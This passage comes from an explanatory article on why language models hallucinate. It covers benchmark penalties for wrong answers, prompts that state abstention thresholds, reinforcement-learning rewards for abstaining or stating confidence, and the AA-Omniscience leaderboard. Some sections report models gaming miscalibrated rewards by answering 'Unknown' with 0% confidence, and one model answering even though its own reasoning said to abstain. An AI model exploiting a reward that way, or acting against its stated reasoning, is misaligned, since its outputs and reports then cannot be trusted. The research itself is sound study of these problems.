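In the main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they put all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with default settings, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. (The article identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5, but the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

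The technique was the answer-twice consistency check from the first section, which returns "I don't know" when a model's two answers disagree. The team ran each model with and without the check, first on the question alone (closed rubric) and then with a stated reward for abstaining (open rubric), equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The table gives scores per 100 questions for the two smallest penalties.

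| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

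In the first two columns, as in the earlier sections, the check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its net score. With an open rubric, the check raises every score. All these differences are statistically significant. A hidden penalty would be enough if the only aim were to make this technique look worthwhile.

The case for stating the rule depends more on the third column, where there is no penalty (L = 0). The instruction there is always to answer, so the team replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points comes from this prompt, since abstaining can't raise accuracy, and a developer that cared only about closed-rubric accuracy could use the same trick. The column shows that a system told the rule can abstain when there is a penalty and guess when there isn't, so the developer no longer has to sacrifice accuracy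 to get a more cautious system.

Stating the penalty also improved the models' scores without any check. At L = 1 it added 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. This changed the ranking, because Claude Opus 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 7 to 2 under the closed rubric, which hid the penalty, but lost by 14 to 22 under the open rubric, which stated it. The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison between models, so the scores don't establish which is better, but they do show that closed and open rubrics measure different things. When asked the questions without any instruction, Grok 4 gave wrong answers about 47% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 30%, even though Claude ranked lower on the open rubric.

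At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the increase was too small. When the instruction implied a threshold of 75%, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

SimpleQA may exaggerate this overconfidence. According to Epoch AI, the questions were originally chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could be overconfident on these. Google's revision also improved the accuracy of the answer key, which suggests the original key contained errors. Such errors lower scores especially sharply at L = 9.

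### Would developers respond?

The case study doesn't show that any developer would select systems by penalized or open-rubric scores, or that a better score would be worth what it takes to achieve.

The check triples the number of model calls because it needs two answers and a judgment. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, including $949.52 for Grok 4, and a company that adopted the check would pay for the extra calls on every user question. The benefit also shrinks for three of the four models once the question states the penalty. With an open rubric at L = 1, the check adds 12 points for GPT-5 and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 4 for Grok 4 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer might well decide that 3 points don't justify the extra calls. Kalai and colleagues say they chose the check for its simplicity and that other techniques are more effective or efficient. A model that had learned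 in training when to abstain wouldn't need the extra calls.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also wants benchmarks to treat abstentions separately from errors, but calls the reform "necessary, not sufficient". Ravikumar distinguishes the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and the product decisions a company makes when it deploys the model. New scoring would affect the choice of model, but it would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark, and it would not fix deployment decisions. On this view, part of the incentive to guess would remain even if every benchmark adopted open rubrics.

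Developers might also resist the new scores. In *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, Weisser, the chief technology officer of Exxeta, calls confidence targets elegant but doubts that there are incentives to adopt them. Weisser points out that benchmarks showcase models as well as measure them, so new scoring would upset rankings and the business models that depend on them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* also asks what would persuade competing companies to adopt tests that draw attention to their products' flaws.

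Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "socio-technical" problem, since influential leaderboards would have to adopt the changes. Their results suggest an easier first step than a penalty, which is for leaderboards to keep accuracy as the main figure and tell models to guess. The order of the four large models would barely change, but Claude Opus 4.5 would rise from 37 to 46 and almost catch up with GPT-5 and Grok 4. A developer could then make its model more cautious in ordinary use without losing much on the leaderboard, as long as the model still guessed when told to. This would remove a reason to build models that always guess, but it wouldn't reward a model for abstaining at the right times.

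Leaderboards based on human votes have no fixed penalty to state in the question, because people write their own prompts and there is no answer key. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of eight computer science researchers, found that all eight preferred these leaderboards to those based on fixed benchmarks. Participants also asked for hallucination metrics, which suggests some demand for them, though eight people are too few to show how widespread that demand is.

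### Objections to the method

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. They reply that people behave differently in exams and in everyday life because they know which situation they are in. If a benchmark's instructions state when guessing is welcome, a model can make the same distinction and doesn't have to treat every question as an exam. They also allow the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users see it. A company that builds a medical product could set a high threshold there without involving its users.

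This answers only part of the objection, because a model could learn to be careful when it sees a threshold and still bluff when it doesn't. The results for Grok 4 show how large the difference between the two can be. Benchmark designers could check for it by also asking each question without a rubric and reporting the wrong answers separately. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, although they note that assessing different harms is hard.

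Another objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Stating it makes the grading fair, as the exam comparison suggests, but the choice can still affect which model ranks first. With open rubrics, GPT-5 scored 50 points and Grok 4 scored 49 at L = 0, but Grok 4 led by 22 to 18 at L = 1. Publishing scores at several thresholds would show this. Anyone ranking models by a single number would still have to choose how to weight those scores, and a developer could argue for the weighting that favored its model.

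The division into right, wrong and abstain is also crude. Weisser argues that many everyday requests are hard to sort into right and wrong, and that the user's intent matters at least as much. In a section on this "false trichotomy", the preprint concedes that the scheme ignores how serious an error is and how uncertain the model was. Someone who asks for a birthday might find "sometime in autumn" useful, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention. A biography might contain fifty true statements and one false one, and the scheme would count the whole text as an error unless the grader allowed for degrees. Sometimes the best reply is a question, for instance when a user asks about phones without saying whether they mean cellphones or landlines.

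Kalai and colleagues argue that the three categories are better than two because they at least let a model answer "I don't know." They would like later benchmarks to handle hedged answers such as "I would guess", but they note that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Ravikumar limits the reform to questions with discrete answers and leaves partial answers in long texts as an open problem. Ravikumar would also exclude safety refusals from the abstention count, because a model that declines to give dangerous instructions may be able to give them correctly.

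A model can follow the threshold rule only if it has some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that models have this on inputs unlike their training data. Its example is a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who can't operate on the boy turns out to be his mother. In the changed version, the mother dies and the surgeon is the father, but models that had seen the original many times gave strange answers, such as that the surgeon was the boy's other mother. A penalty would lower the score for such an answer, but telling the model about the penalty wouldn't stop it from giving the answer if it was confident that it was right.

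## Whether models respond to a penalty, in the prompt and in training

In the Nature case study, four large models abstained more as the threshold stated in the prompt rose, in all but one case. In most similar tests on other models, a bigger penalty in the prompt changed little. Training has a much larger effect. Small models learn to abstain when they lose reward for wrong answers, but it has been harder to teach a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gives.

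### Penalties in the prompt

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". The control prompt gave no scores. In the other prompts, they told the model to maximize its expected reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Under those penalties, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above 50%, 83%, 96% or 99%, respectively.

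On GSM8K, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0, while at a penalty of L = 100, a model that answers everything averages about −5 points per question if it gets 6% wrong and about −35 if it gets 36% wrong.

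The exception was GPQA, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at L = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both rates are still far too low for a threshold of 99%, since no model got more than about three quarters of the GPQA questions right.

Models sometimes answered even when their reasoning expressed doubt. At L = 5, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning described a GSM8K question about two salaries as ambiguous and gave "I don't know" as the safest reply, but the model then answered with a wrong number.

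In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, many of them small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used GSM8K, the Diamond subset of GPQA, and HLE, with penalties up to 100. Their prompt gave the scoring rule, followed by "Provide your best answer in your own words and state your confidence level". The models' abstention rates and stated confidence changed little as the penalty rose.

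The models stated their confidence, so the researchers could check each decision against it. The table gives results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 + L to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if the model had followed its stated confidence |
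|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

At these penalties the threshold is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, so it should have abstained on most questions, but it usually answered. Qwen3-Next looks more consistent only because it was so overconfident that its stated confidence often met the threshold. For the last column, the researchers automatically applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence. This raised every model's score, but none of the ten scored above zero, because their stated confidence in wrong answers was too high. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, ignoring their stated confidence lowered their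 scores less. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score there from 0.25 to 0.32.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding abstention in *I-CALM*. Their main prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when p is above 70%. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to check whether the answer it had withheld was right.

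With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 32% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 68% to 52% for Llama 3 8B. But a model following the 70% threshold would have got at most 30% of its answers wrong, and none of the three did that well. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question under the prompt's scoring rule, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

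The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs. The implied thresholds below follow from the same formula.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers it withheld | Right answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

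GPT-5 mini clearly did not set its threshold for answering according to the scoring rule. It behaved almost the same whether it should have answered nearly everything or only when virtually certain. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 had no visible effect. A higher reward for abstaining had a large effect, but even when abstaining earned 40 points, the model still gave about two thirds of its right answers, which earned 1 point each.

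### Why the results differ from the Nature study

The studies all found that models abstain too little. In the Nature study, for example, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Their findings differ on whether a higher penalty changes how often models abstain.

The choice of task explains part of the difference between studies. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same 11 models almost the same multiple-choice prompt on MedQA and GPQA, and the models abstained only on GPQA. They suggest that harder questions make it easier for a model to detect its own uncertainty. The Nature study used SimpleQA, whose questions are hard and where leaving the answer blank is a natural response. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found almost no response to the penalty on HLE, which is also very hard.

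Model generation explains less of the difference in how models respond to a penalty. GPT-4o reacted most in its study, though it was one of the oldest models tested, and newer reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no advantage. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to the penalty in the HLE study, but the full I-CALM prompt made it leave more than 40% of PopQA questions blank. Size might matter, since the Nature study tested flagship models and the other two 2026 studies tested mostly small ones, but none of these studies separated the effect of size from the effect of the prompt's wording.

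The prompt's wording seems to matter most. The Nature rubrics gave credit for abstaining instead of deducting the equivalent for errors, and GPT-5 mini responded strongly to credit for abstaining but not to a larger penalty. The Nature rubric for L = 0 also told models to guess, so some of the rise in abstention between L = 0 and L = 1 probably came from dropping that instruction. Wang and colleagues asked for "your best answer", which may have pushed their models toward answering. Adding an explicit instruction to abstain when not confident enough made almost no difference, but the prompt still asked for a best answer.

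Prompts can make models abstain. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, without stating any payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the PopQA questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. But the models can't turn a number stated in the prompt into the right amount of caution. Testing the same models with both wordings on several tasks would show how much of the disagreement is due to wording.

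### How a three-valued reward works

Training can act more directly than a prompt can on a model's decision whether to answer. In most of these studies, the model writes several responses to each question, and reinforcement learning makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A response's reward minus that average is called its advantage.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The advantages are:

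| Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| −3 | −1.25 | +2.25 | −1.75 | +1.25 |

A binary reward discourages abstaining and wrong answers equally. With a penalty for wrong answers, training makes the model more likely to abstain on this question. If the model had instead got four answers right and two wrong, the average reward at L = 1 would be +0.25 and abstaining would have an advantage of −0.25, so training would make the model more likely to answer.

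In general, abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average is negative. With R right and W wrong responses, this happens when R < LW, or

R/(R + W) < L/(1 + L) = t

The group thus gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right. Training encourages the model to abstain on exactly the questions where that estimate is below the threshold, so nobody has to label in advance which questions it should skip.

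Training with a penalty can fail if the model never abstains during training, because there are then no abstentions to reinforce. It can also fail if the model abstains on every attempt at a question, because every reward, and so every advantage, is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. A large penalty makes the second failure more likely, because a few early mistakes outweigh many right answers. Once the model has stopped answering, it can no longer discover which questions it could get right.

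The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO, which is widely used, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose six responses are wrong and two are abstentions. Before the division, abstaining has an advantage of 0.75 with a penalty of L = 1 and 6.75 with L = 9. After the division, the advantage is 1.73 in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in any group with only two different rewards. In the paper's training runs, groups that included correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions were rare and became rarer.

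### Training with one fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a three-valued reward at L = 1 with a binary one. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average percentages for the tests in which the models could not look anything up.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
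| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32 | 53 | 15 | −21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 37 | 63 | 0 | −27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 31 | 21 | 49 | +11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23 | 61 | 16 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary reward | 29 | 71 | 1 | −42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-valued reward | 19 | 13 | 69 | +6 |

This is direct evidence for the mechanism behind OpenAI's argument. The binary reward raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points, but it nearly eliminated abstention and increased wrong answers. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than 30 points, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the binary reward.

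A simpler method is to train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues tried this, counting a question as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training, Qwen2.5 answered only 11% of questions wrong, but it also answered only 10% right. Training with the three-valued reward produced almost twice as many right answers with about the same number of wrong ones.

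Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty by training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of L, using competition mathematics problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark.

| L in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
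| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The smallest penalty almost halves the errors and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Larger penalties remove many more right answers for each error they prevent. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 removes another 2.5 points of wrong answers and 19 points of right ones. Training with the larger penalty is still worthwhile if errors really are that harmful. When scored at L = 10, the model trained for that penalty gets 35 points per 100 questions, and the one trained without a penalty gets −26.

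The models trained with a penalty also abstained on problems that were harder than average. The model trained at L = 1 abstained at least half the time on 154 problems. The model trained without a penalty got only 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% of the full set. The model trained at L = 10 abstained at least half the time on 878 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 75% of those right. Abstaining on them gave up many correct answers, but it was still the better choice on average because 75% is below the 91% threshold.

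Larger penalties sometimes made the model abstain on almost every question. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. At L = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training and then fell to about 10% by step 300, while the model kept abstaining on most of the hard ones. At L = 20, the researchers report that the model ended up abstaining on everything, although a caption in their appendix describes only a partial shift to abstention. On medical questions, the same model abstained more than 99% of the time at L = 10. Abstaining that often may have been close to the best it could do, because even the medical model trained at L = 5, which answered very selectively, got only 87% of its answers right.

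### Training one model to follow any threshold

Open rubrics need a single model that adjusts to the stated threshold, not a separate copy trained for each penalty. Several attempts to train such a model have failed or nearly failed. In the best-known attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. When He and colleagues repeated the training, the abstention curves for thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% almost coincided.

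Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with the penalty L drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained throughout at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. The changing penalty seems to have acted largely as noise in training, leaving the single model with a moderate level of caution.

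Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with the reward

c − τa

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, a is 1 for any answer and 0 for an abstention, and τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns 0. These are the usual rewards multiplied by 1 − τ, so the best policy is the same. If every response in a group is an answer, τ has no effect on training from that group, because changing it shifts every reward by the same amount and the shift cancels when training subtracts the group's average.

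They trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested at 65% and 85%. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Trained, reward follows the stated threshold | 28% | 22% | +0.009 |
| Trained, reward always uses 75% | 46% | 31% | −0.027 |
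| Separate selector | 31% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Training made the model much more cautious, and the share of all questions it got right fell from about 45% to about 21%. But it barely learned to follow the stated threshold. When the threshold was raised from 65% to 85%, the share of questions it answered fell by 2.0 points, while the share answered by a model whose reward had ignored the threshold fell by 2.2 points. The gap in average reward between the two models varied so much across three training runs that it could be due to chance.

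The best results came from the selector, a copy of the model that the researchers trained only to judge whether a proposed answer is right. It releases an answer only when its estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer could therefore make a system follow the threshold without training the answering model to do so, but each answer would need an extra check.

He and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, did get one model to follow the threshold. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which restored the effect of the penalty. But a wrong answer loses 9 points at a threshold of 90%, so questions with high thresholds can then dominate training and make it unstable. To counter this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where t is the threshold, which shrinks the large penalties without changing the best policy. They started with b = 0, to give a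 strong early signal, and raised it steadily to 1.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model, which started from Qwen3-4B, abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set a threshold of 10% and on about 49% when it set 90%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to about 81%. The model did respond to the threshold, but it fell short of the 90% target, which would require at least 90% of its answers to be right.

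Division by the standard deviation can't explain all the earlier failures, because neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Terven and colleagues used it. The rest of the ByteDance analysis fits those failures. Mohamadi and colleagues used the full penalties throughout, which corresponds to b = 0 and risks letting the highest penalties dominate. The reward c − τa corresponds to b = 1 throughout, which He and colleagues found can make it harder for a model to learn when to abstain. The amount of training could also explain the failures, since the ByteDance team used 30,000 questions, Mohamadi and colleagues about 4,000 and Terven and colleagues 504.

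He and colleagues report that the method also works on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model trained in any of these experiments. It is still much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose developers do not publish their reward functions.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A different approach trains the model to give an answer together with a confidence, and leaves the decision about whether to show the answer to a simple rule. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that adds the Brier score's penalty to the ordinary reward for being right. With stated confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, and then expects to earn

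p − p(1 − p) = p²

A better answer therefore always earns more. This would not be true with the Brier penalty alone, because a model can avoid that penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Giving too much weight to calibration causes the same problem. With twice the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. In that case, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would do better, earning 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this by training three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters with various reward functions. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, with some of the source texts removed.

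| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model trained with the doubled penalty lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With that penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, but fell almost to zero on another, DeepMath-103K. Some of the models trained with faulty rewards replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

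Rewards that give no incentive to answer wrongly mostly kept accuracy close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness. One exception, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K questions from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues also proved that every such reward is a weighted mixture of wrong-answer penalties at different thresholds, plus a bonus for being right, so training for honest confidence and training with penalties are closely related in theory.

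The two approaches can give different results in practice. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained models with a model trained on the reward of Damani and colleagues, which answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The two approaches scored almost equally at L = 0. The penalty-trained models led by 1.5 points per 100 questions at L = 1 and by 18.6 at L = 10, where the confidence model abstained on 55% of the problems. Many of the confidence model's correct answers had a stated confidence just below the threshold. Its practical advantage is that a single copy works for every threshold.

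### Whether learned abstention carries over

Medicine provides the clearest test of whether a model trained to abstain also abstains well on a different kind of question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, whose questions are mostly short, and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient's case and are typically ten times as long.

| L in training | Threshold | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: answers that were right | MedQA: answered | MedQA: answers that were right |
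|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |

The model was almost as cautious on both tests as it had learned to be in training, and the answers it gave were right more often than the threshold required. Because the model was weak, this caution also left it with far fewer right answers. At L = 5, it answered only about 5% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 53% when it answered every question.

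Both tests use multiple-choice medical questions, so moving from one to the other is a small change. Terven and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA and tested it on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Training reduced the share of questions the model answered from 57% to 10% and the share of its answers that were wrong from 74% to 49%. The model abstained more on the new questions, but it didn't judge well enough when to abstain. At the two main test thresholds, every method they tried, including the selector, scored worse on average than always abstaining. Strict grading may explain part of the shortfall, since a human check of some responses found correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected.

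He and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and HotpotQA. They tested it on eight benchmarks, which also included science questions and two tests of obscure facts, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. The model's average response to the threshold across all eight is encouraging, but an average doesn't show whether the model adjusted on every benchmark.

Learning to abstain on reasoning problems may not help a model abstain when it doesn't know a fact. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, and in 59% of them the model gave effort as its reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Long, tangled reasoning is a useful warning sign in a logic puzzle, but it would be absent when a model makes up a birthday, because the answer takes only a few words.

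Questions about invented people or works would be an even harder test. All the transfer tests above used questions that have a correct answer, so they measure whether a model abstains when it is likely to get the answer wrong. If someone asks for the plot of a novel that doesn't exist, every plot is wrong, and the model has to detect that the title is unfamiliar. Such questions would be easy to add to training, because a three-valued reward would favor abstaining in every group that contained an abstention. These experiments did not test whether a model trained only on questions that have answers would abstain on invented ones.

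## Factual-question leaderboards that adopted a penalty, and those that did not

Training with a penalty can make a model abstain, and a public ranking that penalizes wrong answers could give developers a reason to train that way. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests and ranks models, launched such a ranking in November 2025, about two months after OpenAI's preprint. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts a point for every wrong answer, and since January 2026 the results have counted toward the company's main index. Most other well-known tests of factual knowledge still rank models by accuracy.

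### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) took its argument from Kalai and colleagues and its formula from the SimpleQA paper, with the penalty set at L = 1. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. It also used trial runs on models from many labs to keep the set difficult. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

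A second model gives each reply one of four grades. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Sample reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model is not certain of the value | 0 |

Artificial Analysis reports the net score on a scale from −100 to 100.

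A partly right answer scores the same as a blank, so rounding the figure is safe but gains nothing. The line between partly right and incorrect can be strict. For a question about a software version, the grading instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect because the reference is "1.5.0". They are more lenient toward hedging. In one sample reply, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, and the instructions grade the reply "not attempted". A model can therefore offer a tentative guess without risking a point, which is a crude way to handle the hedged answers that Kalai and colleagues left to later benchmarks.

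Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when given a difficult question. The question-writing agent had favored questions that leading models found hard, so the same models would do better on the questions people ordinarily ask.

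The penalty changed the ranking considerably. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5's net score was about −10 and Grok 4's was about zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its net score was about −6, ahead of GPT-5.

Whether Haiku ranks above GPT-5 depends on the size of the penalty. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 23 more right answers than Haiku and about 28 more wrong ones, so about 45% of its extra answers were right. That is just below the 50% needed to break even when a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1). Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point, because a model that never answers ranks so high under the current rule. The break-even share would then fall to a third, and GPT-5 would have led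 Haiku by about 14 points to 5.

### What the prompt tells the model

A short instruction before each question tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The paper describes this as telling the model to answer only if it is confident, but the printed prompt doesn't mention confidence.

The instruction is not an open rubric, because it doesn't state the one-point penalty (L = 1). Like OpenAI's Model Spec, it ranks the outcomes without specifying how much better one is than another. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure therefore follows the instruction as well as one that answers whenever it is at least 55% sure, but the second will score higher on average.

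Artificial Analysis publishes the formula, so developers know the penalty and can train for it. Kalai and colleagues' fairness objection to hidden penalties therefore doesn't apply. The score still depends on how each model interprets "better", which a sentence in the prompt stating the penalty would fix. The effect of adding that sentence is uncertain, because most models responded little to the size of a stated penalty in the experiments described earlier.

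### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis halved the benchmark to 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy to separate models, dropped the 600 it had published with the first version, repaired ambiguous or faulty ones and added new ones. The penalty for a wrong answer stayed at one point. Repairs matter more here than on an accuracy benchmark, because a correct answer marked wrong by a faulty key loses a point instead of just earning none.

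Most models score lower on version 1.1. The company attributes this to the removal of easy questions and warns against comparing scores across versions. The grader has also changed twice since launch, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna.

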